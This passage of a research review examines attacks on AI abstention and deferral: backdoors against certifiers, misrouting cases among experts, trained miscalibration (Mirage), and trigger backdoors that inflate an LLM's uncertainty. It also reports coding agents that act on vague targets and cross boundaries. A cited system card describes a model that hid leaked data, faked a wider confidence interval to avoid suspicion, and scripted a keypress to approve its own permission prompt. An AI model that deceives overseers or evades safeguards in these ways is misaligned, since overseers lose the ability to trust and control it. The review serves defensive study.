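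Ledda and colleagues also mixed 800 images from ten unfamiliar classes with 8,000 familiar ones, and attacked the unfamiliar images to make classifiers more certain about them. They measured how often a random unfamiliar image had higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, where chance would give 0.5. Six classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.84 before the attack. Five of them fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth, which had scored highest at 0.84, fell to 0.35, so it was usually more certain about an unfamiliar image than about a familiar one.

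The researchers consider this clear evidence that adversarial training helps, because in 2023 even small changes could completely reverse the order for undefended classifiers. But they did not test any undefended classifier alongside the 23, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also caution that their theory covers only two classes and that a stronger attack might do more damage.

### Making a robustness checker abstain

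Some systems use a network certifier instead of relying on stated confidence. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the classifier's answer. The system uses the answer if the proof succeeds, and otherwise abstains and turns to a fallback, which may be a human. An attacker can make the proofs fail, but can't trick a sound certifier into certifying an answer that a small change could alter.

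Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked certifiers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the classifier learns in training and that a trigger later switches on. Their trigger was a white square, four pixels wide, in the corner of the image. They considered one attacker who trains the classifier and sells it to the victim, and another who only poisons the data by adding a few images that carry the trigger and have random labels. The classifier can't learn a stable answer for images with the trigger, so its scores for the different classes end up close together, and the certifier can't prove that the top class will keep the highest score.

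The table shows the effect of adding 1 percent poisoned images to a set of handwritten digits and a set of German traffic signs. "Provable" training prepares the classifier for certification. The allowed change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 for the digits and 0.005 for the signs.

| Images | Training | Certified without trigger | Certified with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 86.6% | 15.6% |
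| Digits | Adversarial | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Digits | Provable | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Signs | Ordinary | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Signs | Adversarial | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| Signs | Provable | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The poisoned classifiers performed almost as well as clean ones on images without the trigger, so a buyer who tested one before using it would have little reason to suspect it. According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1 percent of the data can cut certified robustness (the share of answers the certifier can prove) by up to 95 percentage points. The detailed results show a drop that large only for the attacker who controls training. In that experiment, the classifier still recognized 98.6 percent of the digits with the trigger, but the certifier could prove none of its answers for the largest allowed change. The largest drop from poisoning alone was about 85 points.

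Even a modest number of triggers can overwhelm the people who handle a system's abstentions. Suppose a team handles them for the digit classifier with provable training. Of 10,000 ordinary images, the system passes 280 to the team. If an attacker adds the trigger to 1,000 of the 10,000, the team gets 914 images, 662 altered and 252 ordinary. Lorenz and colleagues note that a human takes at least seconds over a case that a classifier decides in milliseconds, so a rise in abstentions quickly dominates the cost of the whole system.

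They describe how this could happen in an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified results to human reviewers. An attacker poisons a public malware dataset, then puts the trigger into a code library that many developers use. Honest developers' apps that include the library then need manual review too, so the reviewers fall behind and the store can't release updates. In a second example, a sticker on a road sign forces every passing self-driving car to hand control to its driver.

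In one group of results, an attack meant to flood the fallback instead produced wrong answers that were certified and so would never reach it. With provable training and an allowed change of 0.05, the certifier proved that 93.6 percent of answers for digits with the trigger were stable, but it doesn't check whether answers are correct. Classifiers with this training averaged only 8.8 percent accuracy on such digits across the five settings tested, so most of the certified answers must have been wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training which puts so much weight on stability can teach a classifier to give arbitrary answers very firmly.

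Three existing defences against backdoors had little effect. One removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, because the backdoor may depend on them. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the share of answers the certifier could prove for digits with the trigger from 15.6 to 38 percent, still far below the 90.8 percent for ordinary digits. The other two check whether a trigger pushes images towards one class. They detected nothing, because this trigger doesn't favour any class.

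Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, even though tests on ordinary data will suggest that it only needs to handle the occasional hard case. If the fallback is human oversight, this would require enough staff to do all the work that the classifier was supposed to save. Lorenz and colleagues would prefer a guarantee on how often an attacker can force an abstention. The theorems of Goel and colleagues don't provide one, because they don't count abstentions on injected cases.

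### Sending cases to the wrong expert

A system that learns to defer chooses among several decision-makers, which gives an attacker more options than triggering or preventing a question. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* tests attacks on this choice. In a two-stage system, developers first train the classifier and fix the experts, then train an allocation rule that scores the classifier and each expert on every case and assigns the case to the highest scorer.

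The allocation rule's training loss is large when the rule gives a low score to the only decision-maker who would get a case right. The *untargeted* attack, which only has to misdirect the case, changes the image to make this loss as large as possible. The *targeted* attack raises one chosen expert's score to send the case to that expert.

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and three simulated experts. The first expert had 58 classes, the second 47 and the third only 5. Each was right 94 percent of the time on its own classes and guessed on the rest. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the weak third expert. The attacks changed only the allocation of images, so whoever received an image answered as if it were unaltered.

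| Attack | Accuracy of whoever is targeted, alone | Ordinary system | System with SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Send to classifier | 61.0% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Send to expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send to expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send to expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

When the attacker targeted the first or second expert, the ordinary system's accuracy fell almost exactly to that expert's own accuracy, which suggests that nearly every image went to that expert. When the attacker targeted the third expert, the system's accuracy stayed somewhat above the expert's own 5.8 percent, so some images probably went elsewhere. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy more than sending every image to either of the better experts, because it could exploit each expert's weaknesses image by image.

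The researchers' defence, SARD ("smooth adversarial regularized deferral"), adds a penalty to the allocation rule's training loss. For each case, training searches for the small change to the input that most alters the differences between the decision-makers' scores, and penalizes the rule in proportion to how much those differences change. A rule trained this way should keep its ranking of the decision-makers when an attacker slightly changes the image.

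The mathematical guarantee limits the system's loss under the worst allowed attack. If the classifier is within ε₀ of the best it could be and the allocation rule is within ε₁ of the best possible training loss, the system's loss under that attack is at most ε₀ + 0.69ε₁ above the lowest achievable. The factor 0.69 (log 2) applies to the version of the training loss used in the experiments. The guarantee assumes that the available allocation rules are flexible enough, including that some rule can keep a clear and unchanged ranking under every allowed change. Reducing the training loss further is therefore worthwhile, but the lowest achievable loss under attack may still be high, and the guarantee does not limit how many cases any one expert receives.

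On clean images, SARD lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. The experts had raised the system's accuracy from the classifier's 61.0 percent to 72.8, so the defence removed about half of their contribution. Whether SARD is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the attacker always targets the weak third expert, SARD gives higher overall accuracy once more than about 10 percent of images are attacked. The threshold is about 15 percent for the untargeted attack and 42 percent for attacks that target the first expert.

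Even with SARD, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 49.8 percent, below the 61.0 percent the classifier would have achieved without experts. A system that detects signs of such an attack might be more accurate if it temporarily stopped deferring to experts. This comparison favors the classifier, though, because a real attacker could also alter images to fool it.

On two other tasks, the defence reduced performance less when there was no attack. For Californian house prices, the typical prediction error without an attack was 0.17 with or without SARD. An attack that steered cases to the least suitable expert, which was trained only on the north of the state, raised the ordinary system's error to 0.41 but SARD's only to 0.18. For detecting objects in photographs, SARD lowered the score without an attack from 44.4 to 43.9. The untargeted attack cut the ordinary system's score to 9.7 and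 SARD's to 39.0, close to the main model's score of 39.5 on its own.

These results cover only two-stage systems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on the robustness of one-stage systems, which train the classifier and the allocation rule together.

### Getting planted cases selected for labelling

In active learning, the overseer's answers become training data, so a planted case can also affect decisions about later cases. The learner starts with a batch of unlabelled cases and usually asks the overseer to label the ones it is least certain about. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) points out that this helps an attacker, who can place cases on the classifier's current decision boundary and expect the learner to choose them.

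*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists three common measures of uncertainty. *Entropy* is high when the probabilities are spread widely over the classes. *Margin* is the gap between the top two probabilities, and a small gap means high uncertainty. *Least confidence* uses only the top probability and selects the case where it is lowest.

The measures can rank posts differently. Suppose a filter with three classes gives one post probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Margin selects the first post, because its top two classes are tied, while entropy and least confidence select the second. But all three measures would rank a post first if each class had a probability of one third. The under-confidence attack in the 2024 experiments pushed images towards this kind of even split, so an attacker who used it wouldn't need to know which measure the learner relied on.

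Early attacks gave the attacker a great deal of help. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) criticizes one in which the attacker knew the true distribution of cases and labels, as well as the classifier's exact decision rule after every round of labelling. The attacker added one new case per round, which the overseer could label wrongly. A planted case near the boundary wastes a query even if the overseer labels it correctly, though the classifier may still learn something true from it. A wrong label shifts the classifier's boundary to the wrong place, and the next round of questions starts from that boundary.

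The same paper reports that a mixed strategy for choosing cases selected the attacker's cases much less often and defeated the attack, even when the overseer mislabelled those cases. The strategy didn't significantly reduce accuracy or increase the number of queries needed to reach it.

A simple version of this idea is to choose some cases at random. Suppose a batch has 1,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones, and the overseer can label 200. If the learner always picks the most uncertain posts, the attacker can use up all 200 labels. If it picks 100 by uncertainty and 100 at random from the rest, about 91 ordinary posts get labeled. The attacker still uses more than half of the labels, but can no longer use all of them.

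*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* studies "clean-label" backdoor attacks in active learning, in which the planted examples carry correct labels. An overseer who answers every query accurately can still help install the backdoor, because the attack depends on which examples the learner selects.

### Simulated experts and tiny changes

An attacker targeting uncertainty or allocation needs the model's internal parameters, or a good copy of the model, to compute how each pixel affects the output. Ledda and colleagues left the study of attackers without such access to later work. The poisoning attack on certifiers requires less knowledge of the target. The attacker only has to get a few images into the training data and later add a white square, but the images must be in place before the victim trains the classifier.

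Changes of a few brightness steps also have no direct equivalent in text. A seller who wants to slip an advertisement past a content filter has to replace whole words, which a reader may notice. But the seller doesn't have to keep the changes small, because the advertisement only has to remain clear to buyers. SARD's protection against small changes therefore might not cover the edits a seller would make.

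No person answered a query in the experiments on certifiers or on learning to defer. The experiments counted the system's abstentions as load on the fallback, but did not test what happens when real reviewers are overloaded. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the simulated expert was right 94 percent of the time on familiar classes, and stayed that accurate when nearly every image arrived at once. A human specialist would probably slow down and make more mistakes, but might also notice the problem and report it.

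## Experiments on models that misreport their own uncertainty

A model's owner can train it to report the wrong confidence on unaltered inputs. An outside attacker has to alter each input or plant a trigger before training to get the same effect.

A model's reported confidence can be wrong for three reasons. The model may be poorly calibrated, so that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Somebody may have trained it to misreport. Or it may misreport for its own purposes, such as avoiding suspicion. An overseer who sees only the confidence figure can't tell which of these is the cause, and each needs a different remedy. For example, correcting the scores helps with poor calibration, but an owner who trained the model to misreport doesn't want them corrected.

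Researchers have found that many language models are poorly calibrated, and they have deliberately trained models to misreport their uncertainty. There is much less evidence that models misreport it to serve their own goals, and that evidence comes from incidents rather than controlled experiments.

### Training a classifier to be unsure

The strongest demonstration of false ambiguity is Mirage, an attack that Stephan Rabanser and colleagues present in *Confidential Guardian*. They imagine a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to report low confidence on these applicants. The model then abstains, and the applicants face a review so burdensome that many give up, so regulators see few outright rejections.

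The owner starts with an ordinary, well-calibrated classifier and chooses a region, meaning the kind of case on which the classifier should become unsure. Further training treats cases outside the region as before. Inside it, training pushes the classifier's output towards a target distribution with these probabilities:

- ε + (1 − ε)/C for the true class
- (1 − ε)/C for each other class

C is the number of classes, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how far the true class stands out from the rest.

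One experiment used the CIFAR-100 photographs, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. The classifier had to name the group, and Rabanser and colleagues made it unsure about willows but not about other trees. With C = 20 groups and ε = 0.15, each wrong group gets a probability of 0.85/20 = 0.0425, and "trees" gets 0.15 + 0.0425 = 0.1925. "Trees" is still the most likely answer, so the label stays right, but the classifier is only 19 percent confident in it. A system that abstains below 50 percent would therefore send nearly every willow to the overseer.

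The small bias towards the true class keeps the attack hidden. When the researchers set ε to 0, which gives every group the same 5 percent probability, accuracy on willows fell from 92 to 6 percent, a drop that any accuracy check would have revealed.

A second experiment used Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will repay. The targets were applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. With two possible outcomes and ε = 0.2, the classifier should give the right one a probability of 0.6.

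The attack shows up in the expected calibration error. An auditor computes this error by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. If a model is 60 percent confident about 100 cases and gets 90 right, the gap is 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

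| | CIFAR-100 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases targeted | 1.00% | 2.16% |
| Overall accuracy, before and after | 83.98%, 83.92% | 91.71%, 91.78% |
| Accuracy on targeted cases, before and after | 91.98%, 92.15% | 93.61%, 93.73% |
| Expected calibration error, before and after | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Gap in the bin that received the targeted cases | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The classifiers were right about more than 90% of the targeted cases, so most of the cases they marked as unclear were actually clear.

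The willow images alone can't explain the rise in expected calibration error on CIFAR-100. Changing a prediction's confidence affects only the bin it leaves and the bin it joins, so changing the confidence of 1 percent of predictions can raise the error by at most 0.02. The measured rise was 0.116, so most of it must come from other images, and the extra training apparently changed the model's confidence on those too. An owner who changed the model's confidence only on willows would raise the overall error much less, which would make the change harder to detect from that figure.

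### Auditing confidence without seeing the model

Owners usually want to keep their models secret, so an auditor can't simply inspect them. A cryptographic proof that a confidence score came from the model wouldn't be enough either, because the owner could have altered the model itself to produce low confidence. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can rebuild a standard neural network so that its scores change in a chosen region and stay exactly the same everywhere else.

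The defence, also called Confidential Guardian, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy instead. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a statement about hidden information is true without learning anything else.

1. The owner commits to a model cryptographically and can't swap it for another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known labels. For each one, the owner proves what probabilities the committed model gives.
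3. The owner proves which confidence bin each case falls into, and totals the confidence and the right answers in each bin.
4. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a public tolerance, α.

For Credit, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop, so the full reference set of 9,000 cases would take about an hour and about 25 gigabytes. For CIFAR-100, the researchers estimate up to 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so the 10,000 reference images would take up to 39 days. An auditor could use 1,000 images and finish in under four days, but only about ten of them would show willows.

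Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an expected calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03 might be a realistic allowance for an honest model. But their CIFAR-100 classifier had an error of 0.066 before the attack, and their Credit classifier had an error of only 0.029 after it. A limit of 0.03 would therefore have rejected the honest CIFAR-100 model while accepting the doctored Credit model. Checking each bin separately, as the protocol does, would reveal the Credit model's gap of 0.11 between confidence and accuracy. Small bins are noisy, though. In a bin of 25 cases at 60 percent confidence, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.1.

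An owner can also weaken the attack to make it harder to detect. With ε = 0.8 on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 0.068, almost the same as before the attack. The target confidence for willows is then 81 percent, a level that many ordinary images also have. A threshold high enough to send the willows to the overseer would also send many of those images for review.

The defence's main weakness is that the reference data must include the targeted group, and the owner knows which group that is while the auditor doesn't. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the reference data, detection got worse on every dataset. An auditor who collects fresh data prevents the owner from leaving the group out, but this can be expensive. Letting the owner supply the data is cheaper, but the auditor must then trust the owner to include the group.

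Even with full coverage, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. About 194 of the 9,000 Credit cases belong to the targeted group, and the model is right about 94 percent of them at a stated confidence of 60 percent. Suppose the owner also raises the stated confidence to 60 percent on about 650 cases where the model is right only about half the time. The bin's overall accuracy is then 60 percent, which matches the stated confidence, and no labels have changed. An auditor could counter this by running the check separately for different ages and types of loan, which again takes more data.

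A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since honest models are often miscalibrated too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate.

### A planted trigger in a language model

A language model can express uncertainty through the probabilities it gives to possible next words or through stated confidence. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) attacked the probabilities. Their method resembles Mirage but uses a trigger in the prompt instead of a chosen region.

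Researchers trained four open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each. When a question contained a trigger, training pushed the model towards giving every option the same probability, while a second term in the training objective preserved its original top answer. One trigger was a short string before "Answer:". Another changed "Answer:" to "The answer is". A third rewrote part of the prompt in Shakespearean style.

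With the short string, uncertainty rose on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2 percent of questions for the fourth, Yi-34B. Any rise counted as a success, so these figures measure how reliably the trigger works, not how strong its effect is. The attack also worked on medical exam questions, although the training data was general. The lowest success rate on those questions was 57.2 percent, for Mistral-7B. The rate for that model also fell to 76.8 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

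The attacker must be able to train the model, but doesn't need to know how its developer built it. Someone who publishes a modified copy of an open model could do this. A calibration audit would probably miss the backdoor, because ordinary reference questions don't contain the trigger. A system that asks a human whenever the top option has a low probability would behave normally until the attacker used the trigger, then send the human questions the model could answer.

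Zeng and colleagues did not attack the confidence stated in the models' answers. Many applications rely on stated confidence because the probabilities of a commercial model may not be available.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

Models' stated confidence is often unreliable even without an attack. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An overseer who relied on these figures to decide which cases to examine would examine hardly any.

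Larger or more specialized models state more varied confidence levels, but these can still mislead. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 forecasts from a model called EF-8B. The model's stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50 percent and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93 percent came true 70 percent of the time, and those stated at 75 percent came true only 44 percent of the time. A system that asked for help only when its confidence was below 90 percent would have acted alone on the 93 percent forecasts and been wrong on 30 percent of them.

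The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. They conclude that the model's internal state contains a well-calibrated estimate that its stated confidence does not accurately report.

This comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion. The two measures were equally good at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, scoring 0.756 and 0.758 on a scale where chance gives 0.5. A correction table that replaced "93 percent" with "70 percent", for example, could have fixed much of the calibration error without any access to the model's internals. But on questions from one unfamiliar news source, the score for stated confidence fell to 0.587. A correction table can't fix that, because the stated confidence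 levels barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence of a separate internal signal. Probes of Qwen-2.5-7B's internal activity could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence. The two signals lay in almost perpendicular directions, so a change in one implied almost nothing about the other. Measured another way, the directions were slightly aligned when the model only rated its confidence (a similarity of +0.26 on a scale from −1 to +1) and opposed when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply (−0.63). If other models behave the same way, a system should ask for the answer and the confidence separately.

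*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly reports that probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence acted more like a yes-or-no check on whether the result looked plausible. When an instruction has a hidden ambiguity, a wrong reading often produces a plausible result, so this kind of confidence score would give the overseer no reason to look.

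A different test checks whether a model's language matches its consistency. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, count how often its answers agree, and estimate how certain each answer sounds. If the model gives the same answer in six of ten attempts but states it without hedging every time, the gap is 0.4. The score used in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) is 1 when there is no gap at any level of consistency, and 0.5 for a model that always sounds certain. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so they hedge only slightly more when they are less consistent.

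Training can change what models say about their confidence, but not always as intended. In the study of small models, researchers tried to train one of them, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that reflected how much its repeated answers agreed. The preregistered version failed. The researchers then got the method to work with changes they chose after seeing the results, which is weaker evidence than a planned success.

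A model can misreport its uncertainty without having a motive. It may have a useful internal signal of uncertainty that its answers don't reflect because training didn't reward reporting it. Deliberate misreporting would also require the false report to serve some goal of the model's own.

### Whether models ask when instructions are vague

A system can let the model decide when to ask instead of using confidence scores. Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could run commands without approval or stop and ask.

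The table covers five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An agent crossed a boundary if it acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required.

| Harness and model | Asked | Crossed a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% |
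| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% |

These are shares of all runs. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 55.8 to 67.8 percent crossed a boundary. Explicit refusals were rare, at 2.5 percent or less.

Vague targets reduced accuracy the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9 percent were fully correct when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6 percent were when it gave a loose description that fitted several objects. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but many still picked a likely candidate and went ahead.

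Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). As the wording of the intended action became less clear, the share of runs in which Claude Code asked a question rose from 30 to 63 percent, then fell to 50 percent at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, while a vague aim does not. An attacker who could edit instructions might exploit this by making the target unclear to provoke a question, or the aim unclear to make a guess more likely.

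They recommend choosing a harness with a built-in way to ask the user, but their own comparison suggests this may not be enough. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, yet it crossed boundaries equally often and completed fewer tasks correctly. The extra questions seem to have replaced silent stops and correct actions more than harmful ones, which makes them a poor use of an overseer's time when the query budget is limited.

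The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *SWE-Clar*, but told them to seek clarification. The tasks came from 100 software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client until the agent was ready to start. One copy of the agent then built the software while another answered questions about what the client wanted.

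GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on the questions about the client's wishes, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each scored about 84 percent. Astra also built the most programs that passed every test, 67 out of 100. Across the nine models, those that scored higher on these questions usually built better software. Astra may have had some advantage, because the researchers used it to extract the requirements behind the questions and reference answers.

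Strong models can therefore find out most of what they need when instructed to ask. The tests with smaller models can't show whether strong models would ask unprompted. Neither study can show why a model stays silent, because the record is the same whether the model missed the ambiguity or noticed it and hid it.

### Incidents of strategic misreporting

To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence of what the model was doing internally. Anthropic provides some in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing.

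In one episode, users had told an earlier version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It told no one, submitted the leaked value, and deliberately widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

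The model had the exact figure but claimed to be less sure than it was, to avoid suspicion. Anthropic also examined patterns in the model's internal activity that its researchers had linked to particular concepts. No worrying patterns were active during the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. But patterns linked to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active when the model chose the interval. Those labels are the researchers' interpretations, though here they fit what the model wrote in its reasoning.

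In another incident, the system blocked an earlier version of the model from launching a second agent with the permission checks switched off. The model instead launched one with the normal checks and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the command when the permission prompt appeared. The safeguard produced the prompt as designed, but the script answered it in place of the user.

Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and no clear cases in the final version of the model. The company warns that the rate could be higher where there is more opportunity for concealment. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal unrelated to them. "Its own ends" in these cases therefore means completing the task or escaping notice, which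 is close to the incentive of a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests.

Neither incident involved the model asking a person a question in order to steer the answer. The incidents are evidence that a model can conceal things and get around a query, but not that it has created false ambiguity to get permission for something.

Short tests may miss such behaviour. Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of safety testing before letting staff use the model as an agent, but the most concerning behaviours came to light only through monitored use. The company also found signs, in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this suspicion in an early version, misbehaviour rose moderately. A model that asks when it should during an evaluation may therefore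 ask less in ordinary use.

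## Experiments on how people answer under load and selection

A query that reaches the overseer still needs a good answer. KWIK tolerates an overseer's errors only if they cancel out, but experiments show that people often err in one direction. The direction depends on how common violations are among the cases people see, whether anyone tells them when they are wrong, and what information comes with each case. An attacker who controls any of these can influence the answers without tampering with the AI system.

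### Two ways to miss a violation

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no judgments with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *response threshold*, or criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the person needs before calling something a target. For a content moderator, the targets are posts that break the rules. If H is the share of violations the moderator removes and F is the share of innocent posts the moderator removes by mistake, then

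d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A positive c means that the moderator leans towards "keep".

| Moderator | d′ | c | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| With a higher threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| With lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |

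A platform that counted only missed violations couldn't distinguish the last two moderators. If tiredness has made a moderator worse at telling violations from acceptable content, sensitivity falls, and the remedy is rest or fewer queries. A moderator whose threshold has risen can still tell them apart as well as before, so rest won't help. That moderator needs a different mix of cases, different feedback, or clearer instructions about which mistakes matter more.

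A high threshold can be reasonable. If every mistake counts the same and a share p of the posts are violations, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where d′ is the moderator's sensitivity. This is 0 when half the posts are violations, but with a sensitivity of 2 it rises to 2.3 when only 1 percent are. At that threshold, the moderator misses 90 percent of violations and removes hardly any innocent posts. The best threshold returns to 0 if missing a violation is 99 times as bad as removing an innocent post. Moderators need to know how bad each kind of mistake is, because trying to be accurate will lead them to miss most rare violations.

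### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people screened artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

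Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which few items were targets, usually 2 to 5 percent, with one in which about half were. Rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change their sensitivity. People who miss rare targets are therefore like the second moderator in the table.

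The true average is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The effect still seems to be a rise, though. Caruso and colleagues expect 95 percent of future studies to find a rise of between 0.10 and 3.50.

Flooding can therefore do damage before the query budget runs out. Suppose moderators can review 200 queries a day but normally receive 20, ten of which concern real violations. An attacker adds 180 harmless ones. The moderators can still review everything, but the share of violations has fallen from 50 to 5 percent. If they have a sensitivity of 2 and adjust their threshold to minimize mistakes, they go from missing one or two of the ten violations to missing about seven. Real moderators may adjust less, but the attacker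 can gain something without filling the queue. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted roughly in proportion to the drop in prevalence, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point.

Training doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were susceptible too.

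The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. The only one that improved detection inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. False alarms also rose, as expected if the bursts lowered the threshold for reporting a target without changing sensitivity. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that catch trials worked no better than double screening in a breast-screening task.

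### Long watches and false alarms

Flooding also makes the overseer work longer. Psychologists study sustained attention with vigilance tasks, in which people watch for occasional signals over a long period. Attention can lapse during these tasks, but a moderator who catches fewer violations in the fourth hour isn't necessarily tired. People also miss more signals in vigilance tasks when the signals are rarer, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Caruso and colleagues cite early experiments by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the frequency of signals changed only people's threshold for reporting one.

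A platform could find out which problem it has by comparing the moderator's mistakes in the first and fourth hours. If the moderator misses more violations and removes more innocent posts, sensitivity has fallen, and shorter shifts should help. If the moderator misses more violations but removes fewer innocent posts, the threshold has risen. A tired moderator who starts approving everything without reading it would show both lower sensitivity and a higher threshold, so the platform needs to calculate both.

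Repeated false alarms can have a similar effect. Hospital staff who get too many needless computer alerts may start to override them by habit, and an attacker could try to create the same habit by provoking many false queries that resemble the one that matters. But a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are overriding by habit. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, two of them real, and the staff override 95. The five they acted on may include both real alerts, which would be excellent work, or neither, which would be useless. An auditor therefore has to find out which alerts were real, and when only two in a hundred are, it takes thousands of alerts to measure the miss rate with any precision.

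### Moving the boundary of a concept

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people became more willing to say "yes" as targets became rare, whereas people in the searches for rare targets became less willing. Their participants, all Harvard students, judged one item at a time. In the first study, each participant saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and decided whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, this share then fell in steps to 6 percent. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

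| Study | Participants | What changed | Effect on borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | More called blue |
| 2 | 39 | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become rarer | More called blue |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with some participants told to stay consistent and some also offered money | More called blue |
| 4 | 37 | The fall was sudden for some participants | More called blue |
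| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer called blue |
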